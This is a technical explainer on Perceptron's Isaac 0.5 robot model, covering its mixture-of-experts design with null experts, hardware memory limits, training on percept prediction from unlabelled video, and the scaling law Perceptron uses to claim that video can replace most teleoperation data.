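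Suppose the parcel robot gets the instruction "put the parcel in the box for its postcode". Perceptron feeds the instruction, the camera images, the time, the arm's joint positions and its recent commands into the network as one sequence of tokens. Each token is a list of numbers that the network updates layer by layer.

A layer works in two steps. First, attention lets each token take in information from earlier ones, so a token for the arm's position can reflect where the parcel is. Then the feed-forward step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network outputs text, image coordinates, an estimate of the task's progress, or movements written as tokens. A separate part called the Flow expert produces continuous movements.

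Perceptron's diagram of the model has two more stages between the data and the network, mHarmony and sequence packing, but the model card defines neither. Sequence packing usually means joining short training examples end to end to fill a sequence of fixed length, so that the network doesn't waste computation on blank padding. mHarmony comes before sequence packing in the diagram and may be a common format for the different kinds of data. Perceptron's code for its earlier models used a similar format, an ordered stream of events of different types.

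The card doesn't name the Qwen model behind the backbone, or main network, but the layout matches two 35-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Nvidia lists 40 language layers for Qwen3.6 and 256 experts, eight of them used per token. AxionML's page for a compressed copy of Qwen3.5, *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-NVFP4*, gives the same numbers plus one shared expert. *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post on the Qwen3.6 page, also notes that the two designs are identical. Perceptron probably started from one of these models, and the extra billion parameters may belong to the parts that generate movement.

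### How a mixture of experts works

In an ordinary network, the feed-forward step uses the same large block of parameters for every token. A mixture of experts divides that block into many small networks and runs only a few of them for each token. The idea dates from 1991 (Pan, Li and colleagues, *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, 2026), and most large open models now use it. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token.

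The dimensions on AxionML's page show how much this saves. Each expert has three tables of 2,048 × 512 numbers, or about 3.1 million parameters, so

all experts: 256 × 40 layers × 3.1 million ≈ 32 billion

experts used by one token: (8 + 1) × 40 layers × 3.1 million ≈ 1.1 billion

More than 90% of the Qwen model's parameters are therefore in its experts, and each token uses only a few of those experts. Including attention and the other parts, about 3 billion parameters are active per token, roughly a twelfth of the network. Perceptron does not give an active parameter count for Isaac 0.5 on the model card, so the Qwen figure is the best available guide.

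A small component called the router decides which experts to run. It multiplies the token's numbers, x, by a table of learned weights to get a score sᵢ for each expert. The layer then runs the K experts with the highest scores and combines their outputs:

y = E_shared(x) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is its weight, which increases with the expert's score. E_shared is the shared expert, which runs for every token. Pan and colleagues trace the shared expert to DeepSeek, whose researchers wanted one place for common knowledge so that the other experts would not each have to learn it.

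During training, experts that get more tokens early on improve faster, so the router sends them still more, and the rest learn little. To counter this, developers usually add to the training error a penalty that is lowest when all experts receive equal shares of tokens. Pan and colleagues warn that a penalty that is too strong makes the model worse, while one that is too weak leaves experts idle.

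### The null route

Ordinary routing gives every token the same number of experts, whether it represents a postcode digit or bare conveyor belt. In MoMa, at Meta, the founders had tried letting tokens skip whole layers, but this made the model worse at generating output because the decision to skip depended on later tokens.

Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues (2026) found a way around this in *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity*. The paper came out in January, seven months before Isaac 0.5. They all list Perceptron as an affiliation, and they include both of its founders. They gave the router one extra score, for a null expert that outputs zero and requires no computation, and copied that score M times. The layer selects the K highest scores among the N real experts and the M null copies, so it runs one fewer real expert for each null copy selected. The selection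 depends only on the token's own scores, so it works the same way in training and in generation.

If S is the set of real experts among the K highest scores, the weights are

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), with the sum over all j in S

and every other expert has a weight of zero. The weights of the chosen experts always add up to one, so the output doesn't shrink when null copies take some of the places.

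A small example with invented scores has six experts, six null copies and K = 4:

| Token | Scores of experts 1 to 6 | Null score | Experts used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image patch with a postcode digit | 2.4, 0.3, 1.7, 1.1, −0.5, 0.1 | 1.0 | 1, 3 and 4 |
| The word "postcode" in the instruction | 1.9, 1.5, 0.8, 2.2, 1.1, 0.2 | 0.5 | 1, 2, 4 and 5 |
| Image patch with bare belt | 0.6, 0.2, −0.4, 0.9, 0.1, −1.0 | 1.3 | None |

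For the digit, three experts score above 1.0 and a null copy takes the fourth place. The three experts' weights are 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. For the word "postcode", five experts score above the null score, but there are only four places, so expert 3 is left out. The belt patch uses no routed expert and goes to the next layer with only the shared expert's output added.

The null score acts as a threshold here because there are at least as many null copies as places. If there were only two copies, they would fill two of the belt patch's four places, and the layer would have to run experts 4 and 1 even though both scored below the threshold.

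The number of copies also sets how much work the network skips on average. Kilian and colleagues apply the balancing penalty to all the options, real and null:

L = (N + M) Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

where fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to option i and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives it. If the tokens spread evenly, real experts fill a share ρ = N / (N + M) of the places, so a developer who wants a particular ρ needs

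M = N(1 − ρ) / ρ

With 256 experts and ρ = 0.5, there are 256 null copies, and a token with eight places would use four real experts on average. The penalty encourages this average but does not guarantee it. The network learns to skip experts where that harms its predictions least, without any labels marking tokens as unimportant.

Kilian and colleagues credit MoE++ (2024) with introducing null experts, and Meituan's LongCat-Flash used a version of them in a model with 560 billion parameters. Some earlier designs passed the token through unchanged instead of outputting zero. The Perceptron researchers tried this too but abandoned it, partly because some of their networks were sending almost no image tokens to real experts within the first few hundred training steps.

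### What the null experts gained

Kilian and colleagues tested the method on networks that answer questions about images. They started from ordinary Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and converted each feed-forward block into 64 experts. In their longest test, they trained two versions of the larger model on 209 billion tokens. One always used four experts per token. The other used zero to eight, with a target average of four, so both needed about the same computation. The table gives average scores for both versions and for Isaac 0.2, which has no mixture of experts.

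| Kind of test | Isaac 0.2 | Always four experts | Zero to eight experts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing | 70.7 | 75.7 | 76.4 |
| Reading text and charts | 83.6 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Counting | 69.0 | 69.8 | 71.9 |
| General questions | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.2 |

Null experts added between 0.6 and 2.1 points. Except in counting, most of the improvement over Isaac 0.2 came from the ordinary mixture of experts, which also gave the network about nine times as many parameters. The gains were uneven. The score for counting objects in aerial images rose by four points, but the score on ERQA, a robotics test of reasoning about physical scenes, fell from 40.6 to 39.4. Each version had one long run, so differences of about a point could be chance. The paper has no tests of robot control.

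Kilian and colleagues argue that null experts should only help, because a network with eight places can always learn to fill four of them with null copies and so reproduce the fixed version. In their shorter runs, training error did keep falling as they added null copies. But benchmark scores peaked when real experts filled about half the places, and at a quarter they were below those of a network without null experts. The researchers suspect that a very large block of null copies leaves the router good at deciding whether to run an expert but worse at deciding which one. In their later tests, real experts filled at least half the places.

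Most of the skipped computation was for image tokens. They made up about three quarters of the tokens in the training data and, without null experts, about the same share of the experts' computation. In the most extreme setting, where real experts filled only a sixth of the places, the image share of that computation fell to around 40%, and more than 60% of all tokens used no routed expert. But benchmark scores began to drop well before that setting, so a usable model would skip less.

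The amount of computation also depended on the task. The network concentrated its experts on the relevant regions of a picture when the prompt asked for one kind of object, and spread them widely when the prompt was vague. This would suit the parcel robot, whose cameras show nearly the same belt, shelf and wall in every frame.

### How much of this applies to Isaac 0.5

Isaac 0.5 very probably uses this method. Perceptron doesn't cite the paper on the model card, but it describes 256 experts and a null route in each layer, with zero to eight routed experts per token and a shared expert that stays active. This matches the paper's design, except that Isaac has four times as many experts. Kilian and colleagues found the same best range of ρ for both of their model sizes and concluded that developers can tune ρ on a small model and reuse the value on a larger one. Applying that conclusion to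 a network of Isaac's size, trained on robot data as well, is a bigger step than the one they tested.

The card gives neither the number of null copies nor the average number of experts per token, but the maximum saving can be estimated from the Qwen dimensions. The eight routed experts in each of the 40 layers together have about 1 billion of the roughly 3 billion active parameters, so a token that skipped them all would still need about two thirds of the usual computation. If tokens used four experts on average, the null route would reduce the active parameters from 3 billion to 2.5 billion, a saving of about a sixth. The ordinary mixture of experts saves much more, by reducing 35 billion parameters to 3 billion.

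Skipping an expert saves computing time. Software for these networks already sorts tokens by expert before processing them, and the null copies come last, so the program only has to cut off the end of the list to skip them.

### Why the model still needs a large computer

None of this reduces the memory the model needs. The router chooses experts again for every token and every layer, so all 36 billion parameters have to stay in memory. At 32 bits each, they take up 144 gigabytes. Rounding them to 16 bits would reduce that to 72 gigabytes, 8 bits to 36, and 4 bits to 18. The sequence itself needs additional memory. Heavier rounding makes the network's outputs less exact, which could matter for an arm that has to place its gripper within a few millimetres.

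Reading the parameters from memory also takes time. If a set of camera images gives 1,000 tokens and each token uses four of 256 experts, an expert receives about 16 tokens on average, and hardly any expert goes unused. The processor then has to read nearly the whole network, even though each token needs only a small part of it. A computer that reads 250 gigabytes a second would take almost 0.3 seconds to read the 16-bit version. In that time, an arm that takes 50 commands a second would carry out 14. The saving is greater when the model writes text one token at a time, because it then reads only the experts for that token.

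The similar Qwen models give an idea of the hardware Isaac 0.5 needs. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3.5-35B-A3B*, a guide to running the model on servers, recommends one graphics processor for the 8-bit version and two for the 16-bit version. LM Studio's *Qwen3.5 35B*, a listing for people running models on their own computers, gives a minimum of 21 gigabytes of memory, which is only enough for a heavily compressed version. A good desktop computer could therefore hold a compressed model of this size, but Isaac 0.5 would need extra memory for the parts that control the robot.

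Small robot computers have far less memory than Isaac 0.5 needs. Barlark's *Ash Fits on the Robot. The Benchmark Lead Is Mostly Homework* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports that even π0.5, with 3.62 billion parameters, ran out of memory at full precision on an 8-gigabyte Nvidia Jetson. A compressed version from Multiverse Computing fits in about 2.9 gigabytes and makes roughly four decisions a second on that computer. Isaac 0.5 would need more than twice the Jetson's memory even at 4 bits per parameter.

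Most users will probably run Isaac 0.5 on a separate computer through Perceptron's policy server. This is a minor inconvenience for an arm fixed beside a conveyor, since the computer can sit next to it and connect by cable. A robot that drives around a warehouse would have to send its camera images over a wireless network and wait for the movements to come back. It would also need a safe way to stop if the connection failed.

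## How the model learns from video that contains no robot commands

Isaac 0.5 trained on ten times as many hours of general video as of robot experience. Imitation learning can't use that video directly, because it needs a command for every picture. A film of someone putting a parcel in a box shows where the hand went and what happened to the parcel, but not which motor commands would make a robot arm do the same. A robot with a two-fingered gripper may have no equivalent movement.

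Small differences between commands can change the outcome. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, it may push the parcel away instead of lifting it. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) describes a way to teach such differences to models that predict video from robot commands. The training data includes robot recordings with small, logged disturbances in the commands, so the models can learn how a disturbance changes the outcome. On three robot set-ups, the models' predicted success rates for policies then tracked the real ones more closely. Ordinary video has no such log, but it shows many outcomes, which Perceptron's method uses.

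### Predicting a percept

Perceptron trains the model to watch part of a clip and predict what will have changed later. It calls the thing being predicted a percept, which is a compact description of a change that matters for a task. Perceptron's examples include an object moving, its position changing relative to another object, something being touched, a grip holding or failing, and progress on the task. The later frames show the outcome, so the model's predictions can be checked against them without any record of robot commands.

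The model card gives this loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

L_percept = E[ ℓ( g_θ(o≤t), z_{t+Δ} ) ]

Here o≤t is everything the model has observed up to time t, and g_θ(o≤t) is the prediction the network makes from it, using its parameters θ. The target z_{t+Δ} is the percept at time t+Δ. The function ℓ measures how far the prediction is from the target, and E is the average over the training examples.

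In a clip of a hand closing on a cup, t could be the moment the fingers touch the cup and Δ could be one second. The target z is 1 if the cup has risen with the hand a second later, meaning the grasp held, and 0 if it has slipped back onto the table. For a yes-or-no target like this, developers often use −ln p as the loss, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the network predicts an 80% chance that the grasp will hold, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when it holds and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 when it slips, so a slip leads to a bigger correction.

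To do well across thousands of such clips, the network has to detect details such as where the thumb is or how full the cup is. A robot needs the same information to choose a grip. Perceptron trains one backbone on both percepts and robot actions so that what the model learns from the clips can carry over to controlling a robot. The model still has to learn from robot recordings which commands put the robot's gripper in the right place.

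Perceptron doesn't disclose on the card how it produces the targets, the formula for ℓ, the value of Δ or the size of a percept. A vision-language model may have written labels for the later frames. Perceptron already sold a service that labels task steps and each hand's activity in egocentric video, so it had the tools for this. Alternatively, an encoder may have turned the later frames into a list of numbers, with no separate entry for "grasp held". The card's description of percepts as "compact representations" fits either method.

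The card also doesn't explain how Perceptron checked the targets. People could have reviewed only a tiny part of a million hours of video. If a labelling program mistook a hand passing behind a cup for a grasp, Isaac would learn the mistake. Some targets are also hard to get from a camera, since a cup about to slip can look just like one in a firm grip. Perceptron could have tested its method on robot recordings, where the gripper's sensors help show whether it was holding something, but the card reports no such test.

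### Whole frames and learned features

Predicting a percept is one of several ways to learn from the future of a video. The most obvious alternative is to predict the future frames themselves. Another is to predict a learned representation, the numbers (or features) that an already trained vision network produces when it processes the later frame. For the cup, the choices look like this:

| Target | What the network predicts | What it keeps | What it discards | Main cost |
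| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole frames | The picture one second later | Nearly everything visible, including shadows and the pattern on the tablecloth | Very little | A large video generator |
| Learned features | A vision network's numbers for that picture | Objects, their parts and where they are | Much of the fine detail of colour and texture | Running the vision network during training |
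| Percepts | "The grasp held and the cup is off the table" | The changes that the description covers | Probably the exact path of the hand, and anything else the description has no place for | Producing and checking the targets |

Frame prediction uses much of the network's capacity to model scenery. It is also a doubtful test of whether a model understands physics. The review *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026) reports that physical understanding is poor across the leading video generators and unrelated to how realistic their videos look.

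Video generators have already learned from huge amounts of footage, and a robot policy built on one inherits what it learned. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, measured this benefit on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots. They trained Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator, without the generator's earlier video training, and its success rate fell by 22 percentage points in tidy scenes and 24 in randomised ones. They then compared two prediction targets, using models that both lacked that earlier training. Predicting features from the image encoder DINOv3 gave success rates 5 and 9 points higher than predicting the compressed frames that video generators use, even though pictures rebuilt from the features were less faithful. So Fast-WAM's strength came largely from its earlier video training rather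 than from predicting compressed frames.

No single prediction target was best in every comparison. In *PreWAM*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) trained otherwise similar policies to predict DINOv3 features, compressed frames or features from the video encoder V-JEPA 2. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the three policies scored within 0.2 points of one another. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as lighting, camera position and instruction wording, DINOv3 features gave the best overall result, but compressed frames did better in the tests that altered the robot or the instructions.

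Learned features aren't necessarily compact either. A 16 × 16 patch of a colour image has 768 values, but the encoder in Meta's RoboJEPA, discussed below, produces 1,664 for a patch that size. Features are useful because they make objects and positions easier to read. If a percept is as compact as Perceptron suggests, it would also be far smaller.

Research on predicting features gives some support to Perceptron's decision to describe changes. When Chi and colleagues had their network predict changes in features instead of the complete future features, success on LIBERO-Plus rose from 76.6% to 77.7%. Using several time gaps at once raised it to 79.1%, which suggests that the undisclosed Δ could matter too. In *ResWAM* (2026), another model that predicts changes in DINOv3 features, the changes were concentrated on the moving arm and the objects it handled. The model succeeded in 80% of trials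 on three real-robot tasks, 10 percentage points more than π0.5. But both systems predict changes in long lists of numbers, and neither study tested short descriptions like "the grasp held".

A robot doesn't have to make these predictions while it works. According to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), the Fast-WAM researchers found that removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than removing it while the robot was running. Isaac 0.5 could therefore benefit from predicting percepts during training without predicting one before each movement.

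### How much prediction helps a policy

Three groups trained a policy with and without a prediction objective. The "without" column shows the success rate when the policy learned only from robot commands.

| Test | Source | Target | Without | With |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 simulated humanoid tasks | Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FLARE* | Features of a later observation | 44% | 55% |
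| 24 simulated kitchen tasks | Zheng and colleagues | Features of a later observation | 62% | 70% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Chi and colleagues | Changes in DINOv3 features | 73% | 79% |
| LIBERO-Plus | Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *LeanWAM* | A short code for the change, plus a summary of a video generator's internal state | 76% | 85% |

FLARE, from Nvidia and three universities, adds 32 tokens to the part of the network that generates movements. Training pushes the network's values for those tokens towards the features of the observation at the end of the action chunk. The total loss is

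L = L_action + 0.2 × L_align

where L_action is the error in the movements and L_align falls as the predicted features become more similar to the real ones. Training the ordinary policy for twice as long made no difference, so the gain didn't come from extra training. The choice of features mattered, however. With features from SigLIP2, a general image encoder, the humanoid score was about 50%. It reached 55% only with features that Zheng and colleagues had trained on robot actions. A rival called UWM, which predicts compressed images, scored 30% on the humanoid tasks despite five times as many training steps. UWM also has a different design, so its target may not be the only reason.

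Other results are more modest. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) compares policies trained with four kinds of prediction to one trained only on actions. All four kinds helped, but on long RoboTwin tasks in randomised scenes they improved results by only 1.3% to 3.7%.

LeanWAM is the closest of these systems to the idea of a compact percept. Li and colleagues first tested how much information about the future a policy needs. They trained small networks to work out a robot's commands from features of the frames before and after a movement, and scored them from 0 (no better than always guessing the average command) to 1 (perfect). The networks scored 0.72 with 32 summary tokens and 0.68 with one. Li and colleagues then trained a code of 1,024 numbers to describe each change between frames. Networks using this code scored 0.81, compared with 0.76 for more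 than 3,000 tokens of ordinary features.

LeanWAM's finished policy doesn't need the video generator, so it produces an action chunk in 25 milliseconds. Four policies that still run a video or image generator took between 308 and 1,040 milliseconds on the same processor. Li and colleagues tested LeanWAM only in simulation.

They also found a limit to learning from video alone. Features from a video generator scored 0.30 on the command test, but 0.66 after the generator had trained on robot video and commands together. When they trained their code without commands, grasping and placing remained distinct, but reaching, lifting and carrying became mixed up. If percepts behave the same way, Isaac could learn from video whether a grasp held, but it would have to learn much of the difference between one arm movement and another from robot recordings. Perceptron trains Isaac on both from the beginning,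 which should help.

### Evidence from video without commands

Most of the gains in the table came from robot recordings, with prediction as an extra training task. Perceptron needs a stronger result, because its general video has no commands at all. Zheng and colleagues tested whether video without commands could help their humanoid robot handle five oddly shaped objects that were new to it, such as a large roll of tape it had to grasp from above. For each object, they filmed 150 demonstrations with a camera on a person's head and recorded 10 by teleoperation. The human video contributed only to L_align. The robot scored 80%, about twice as much as a policy trained only on recordings with commands. However, they tried only five starting positions per object and gave half a point when the robot grasped the object but failed to put it in the basket.

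Nvidia built FLARE into its next humanoid model. *GR00T N1.5* (2025) reports a success rate of 15% on ten new objects without further training, compared with 0% for its predecessor, GR00T N1. The rate rose to 55% after training that included human videos of those objects. Nvidia had also changed the vision-language model and the training data, so the improvement over GR00T N1 can't be attributed to FLARE alone. In both experiments, the people in the videos handled the same objects that the robot was later tested on, and a million hours of general video is much less relevant to any one task.

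*XPACE* (2026) tested a situation closer to Perceptron's. It trained a video generator on different amounts of additional video without commands, then taught it robot actions the same way each time. The generator's error in predicting recorded actions fell by 9.0% with either a quarter or half of the additional video, and by 12.5% with all of it. A lower prediction error doesn't guarantee that a robot will complete more tasks.

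RoboJEPA comes from FAIR, the Meta laboratory where Perceptron's founders used to work, and is evidence for a narrower point. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained networks of up to 8 billion parameters to predict the features of the next frame. To control a robot, they give the model a picture of the goal and search for the commands a that minimise

‖ẑ(a) − z_goal‖

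where ẑ(a) is the model's prediction of the features after those commands, and z_goal is the features of the goal picture. On a real arm, success at grasping, lifting and placing objects rose with model size. Models with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object.

RoboJEPA therefore shows that a robot can act on predicted features without generating pictures. But the model takes robot commands as an input, so Zholus and colleagues could not have trained it this way on films of people unpacking parcels. Its 15,022 hours of video come from robot datasets with 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The video total is higher because several cameras often filmed the same action.

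### No published test without percepts

Perceptron's model card includes no test of Isaac trained without the percept objective. Perceptron does report that models trained on more general video needed fewer robot recordings to reach the same action-prediction error. That result reflects everything Isaac learned from the video, and Isaac also trained on video understanding and locating objects. Better recognition of objects such as parcels and cups could therefore explain some or all of the benefit.

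To find out, Perceptron would have to train two otherwise identical networks on the same data, one with L_percept and one without. That would be expensive at 36 billion parameters, but a much smaller pair would be informative, since a gain of nearly nine points was measurable in LeanWAM, which has 1.4 billion. Other researchers don't have Isaac's training data, but they could add a percept objective to a small open model and train it on public recordings. Chi and colleagues did much the same for DINOv3 features, using robot demonstrations from DROID and human videos from the public collection Something-Something V2.

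## How much robot data a million hours of video can replace

Perceptron trained Isaac 0.5 on a million hours of general video and 100,000 hours of robot experience, with three trillion tokens in all. It doesn't break these totals down further on the model card, so the hours of egocentric video, UMI data and teleoperation data are unknown.

Isaac was probably trained on most of this video in little detail. If all three trillion tokens had come from the 1.1 million hours, with each hour used once, each second of video would have had about 760 tokens. Chameleon, the founders' model at Meta, used 1,024 for a single image. Perceptron must therefore have used very few frames per second, small frames or much heavier compression. That may be enough detail for the model to learn that a parcel slipped, but perhaps not how the fingers lost their grip.

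Perceptron justifies using so much video mainly with a scaling law, a formula that predicts how a model's error changes with the amount of training data. This law covers several kinds of data, so it can estimate how much video would make up for missing teleoperation data.

### From 5,900 hours of teleoperation to 28

Perceptron trained Isaac on a grid of mixtures with different amounts of general video, egocentric video, UMI data and teleoperation data. It measured the held-out action loss, the error in predicting actions on robot recordings kept out of training. On a chart of video hours against teleoperation hours, mixtures with the same loss form a contour line.

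The card gives two points on the contour for a loss of 2.50. Reaching that loss took about 5,900 hours of teleoperation with 1,000 hours of general video, and about 28 hours of teleoperation with a million hours of video. This is the 210-fold reduction that Perceptron advertises.

A power law is the simplest curve that joins the two points. If V is the hours of video and T the hours of teleoperation, then

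T = 5,900 × (V / 1,000)^−k, with k = log 210 / log 1,000 ≈ 0.77

Each tenfold increase in video then cuts the teleoperation needed about sixfold. This ratio is calculated from two published points, and Perceptron's own curve may have a different shape. The table also shows the cost, based on the hourly prices given earlier.

| General video | Teleoperation needed | Cost in China | Labour cost in North America | Basis for the hours |
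| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 hours | 5,900 hours | $430,000–860,000 | $1.7 million | Published |
| 10,000 hours | About 990 hours | $72,000–145,000 | $290,000 | Power law |
| 100,000 hours | About 170 hours | $12,000–24,000 | $48,000 | Power law |
| 1,000,000 hours | 28 hours | $2,000–4,100 | $8,100 | Published |

On this curve, the first 9,000 extra hours of video account for more than 80% of the reduction in teleoperation, with each hour replacing about 33 minutes on average. The last 900,000 hours replace only about 140 hours of teleoperation, or roughly half a second per hour of video.

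The last tenfold increase in video probably wouldn't pay for itself on one robot. It saves at most about $40,000, which is less than 5 cents per hour of video. An hour of video contains 2.7 million tokens (760 a second), so running a model over it would cost about 40 cents at Mk1's price for input tokens, and training takes more computation than running. The extra video makes more sense if 10 to 40 robots each get the same saving from one pretrained model. Perceptron also modelled the cost of buying data and training on it, and the card charts action loss against budget, but its text gives no dollar amounts.

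### What Perceptron has not published about the grid

Someone planning a grid would choose round amounts like 1,000 or a million hours and would be unlikely to choose 5,900 or 28. Perceptron probably fitted a formula to its results and calculated where it reached 2.50. This is reasonable if Perceptron trained models with both more and less teleoperation than each published amount. But if the smallest amount in the grid was 100 hours, the 28 is an extrapolation. The card gives neither the grid points nor the formula.

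The choice of formula matters a lot outside the measured range. A pure power law follows if the two kinds of data multiply each other's effect:

L = c · V^−α · T^−β

Here L is the loss, and c, α and β are constants fitted to the results. Holding L fixed gives the contour above, with k = α/β. The exponent for video would then be about three quarters of the exponent for teleoperation. By this formula, 10 million hours of video would reduce the teleoperation needed to less than five hours, and 100 million would reduce it to less than one.

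Another common form adds the two effects:

L = E + a · V^−α + b · T^−β

E is the error that no amount of data removes, for example because a person could have moved the arm in several equally good ways. Even with unlimited video, the model would need a minimum amount of teleoperation to reach a given loss. That seems more realistic, since video doesn't show which commands move a particular arm. Two data points aren't enough to determine which of these formulas is right.

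Estimating hours from a fitted curve also magnifies small errors in the loss. If ten times more teleoperation lowered the loss by 5%, a 1% error in the measured loss would change the estimated hours by a factor of about 1.6. That could turn a 210-fold reduction into a 130-fold or 330-fold one. The card has no error bars or information about repeated runs.

More important for anyone planning a data budget, Perceptron doesn't state how much egocentric video or UMI data went with the robot data at either point, although it varied both in the grid. UMI recordings show a real gripper's movements, so getting the same result from 28 hours of teleoperation plus 10,000 hours of UMI data would be much less surprising than getting it from 28 hours plus films.

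The result also depends on how Perceptron chose the smaller sets. If its 1,000 hours of video came from a few sources, the model trained on them had less varied video as well as less of it. If the teleoperation recordings repeated the same few tasks, extra hours would have lowered the loss very slowly, and the model with little video would have needed a very large number of them. Either problem would make the 210-fold figure larger than it would be with more varied data.

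The card also doesn't give the size of the models in the grid. Four amounts of each of four kinds of data would make 256 combinations, so Perceptron probably skipped most of them or used models much smaller than 36 billion parameters. A larger model may learn more from the same video, so the amount of robot data that video can replace could differ for the released model.

### What a loss of 2.50 means for a robot

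Perceptron doesn't give a unit for the loss. Isaac can write movements as FAST tokens, a compressed vocabulary of 2,048 discrete symbols, and 2.50 is probably the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct symbol. Giving every symbol equal probability would produce a loss of ln 2,048 = 7.6, while a loss of 2.50 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8% for the correct symbol. This may understate how well the model predicts movements, because several symbols may stand for nearly the same one.

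The loss is an average over whole recordings, while success often depends on a few moments. Suppose the parcel robot spends 5% of each recording closing its gripper and the rest moving through empty air. Doubling the error during the grip would raise the average by only 5%, but the robot might drop most of its parcels. Two models with the same loss can therefore differ in how often they complete a task. A model trained on a million hours of video might be good at choosing where to go but poor at closing the gripper. The card has no comparison of the two mixtures on a real robot.

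The best evidence that prediction error can track success comes from *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia and two universities. The researchers pretrained a vision-language-action model on up to 20,854 hours of egocentric video. Software estimated the positions of 21 points on each hand and converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 joints, so every clip came with approximate commands. The researchers trained separate models on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 20,000 hours, then fine-tuned each on robot demonstrations of five difficult tasks. These included separating a single card from a tight deck, and drawing liquid into a syringe and injecting it into a second tube.

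The error on held-out human video followed an almost perfect line:

L = 0.024 − 0.003 ln D

The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce a negative error for anything above about 3,000 hours, so D is probably in thousands of hours. If so, the prediction error fell by just over a third, from 0.024 to 0.015, as the data grew from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Over the same range, the average task-completion score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, more than doubled, from 0.30 to 0.71.

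This supports Perceptron's use of action loss as a guide, with some reservations. *EgoScale* compared models that differed only in the amount of human video and received the same robot demonstrations. Perceptron compares mixtures that trade one kind of data for another, so two mixtures with equal loss could have different weaknesses. *EgoScale* also measured its error on human hands, whereas Perceptron used robot recordings, which should be more relevant to robot performance. The line can't continue indefinitely, because it reaches zero error at about 3 million hours, and *EgoScale* does not extrapolate beyond its data.

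### Robot recordings and human video in equal amounts

In *HumanScale*, Ma and colleagues pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of egocentric human video and another on 5,000 hours of recordings from many robots, then fine-tuned both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. Software had estimated hand and gripper movements for the egocentric clips. On new recordings of the 15 fine-tuning tasks, the action loss (lower is better) was 0.0067 after egocentric pretraining and 0.0071 after robot pretraining, so by this measure an hour of human video was at least as useful for pretraining as an hour of robot data.

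The gap was wider on 25 tasks that the fine-tuning had not included, with a loss of 0.0204 after egocentric pretraining and 0.0254 after robot pretraining. Increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours did not consistently improve the loss on these tasks, which stayed near 0.025. Over the same range, the loss after egocentric pretraining fell from 0.0234 to 0.0204.

Ma and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of variety in robot recordings. That explanation makes Perceptron's contour easier to believe, because 5,900 hours of repetitive recordings could easily contain less useful information than their length suggests.

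In trials on a real robot, the model with egocentric pretraining succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with unfamiliar ones, compared with 40% and 0% for the model without it. But the researchers didn't test the robot-pretrained model on the robot, so human and robot data were directly compared only on prediction error.

### How Isaac's law compares with other scaling studies

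Dyna Robotics (2026) announced DYNA-2 on 10 August, 16 days before Isaac 0.5. The company had pretrained it on more than a million hours of egocentric video, or roughly 170 years of waking life. In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a third approach: collecting real manipulation data, in this case 270,000 hours from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces.

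Two academic projects measured task completion as well as prediction error. *Ego4WAM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount, variety and labelling of egocentric video. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed up on *HumanScale*, using up to 50,000 hours of egocentric video.

| Study | Data that grew | Range in hours | Measure | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptron | General video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Teleoperation needed for an action loss of 2.50 | 5,900 hours to 28 |
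| *EgoScale* | Egocentric video with hand movements | 1,000 to 20,000 | Task completion on a real robot | 0.30 to 0.71 |
| *HumanScale* | Egocentric video with hand movements | 100 to 5,000 | Robot action loss on new tasks | 0.0234 to 0.0204 |
| *Open-HumanWAM* | Egocentric video with hand movements | 100 to 50,000 | Success in simulated scenes with new backgrounds | 49% to 73% |
| *Ego4WAM* | Egocentric video of 500 tasks, with hand movements | 1,000 to 4,000 | Generalization score on RoboDojo | 5.0 to 7.8 |
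| DYNA-2 | Egocentric video | 1,000 to 1,000,000 | Prediction error on human data | About 12% lower |
| Generalist AI | Manipulation recordings | Up to 270,000 | Next-action error after fine-tuning | Falls predictably |

All of these groups found that more data helped, and none reports a point at which it stopped helping, but they disagree about how much it helps. Dyna trained on four sets of video, from 1,000 to a million hours. Each set contained the previous one and drew on every source in the same proportions. Only the amount of data changes, so this is a cleaner design than the one Perceptron describes. Dyna's fitted error is proportional to D^−0.018, where D is the hours of video, so it falls by about 4% with each tenfold increase. From 1,000 to 20,000 hours it would fall by about 5%, compared with more than a third in *EgoScale*. The models and measures differ, so the two slopes aren't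 directly comparable, but a developer can't treat either as a general law for human video.

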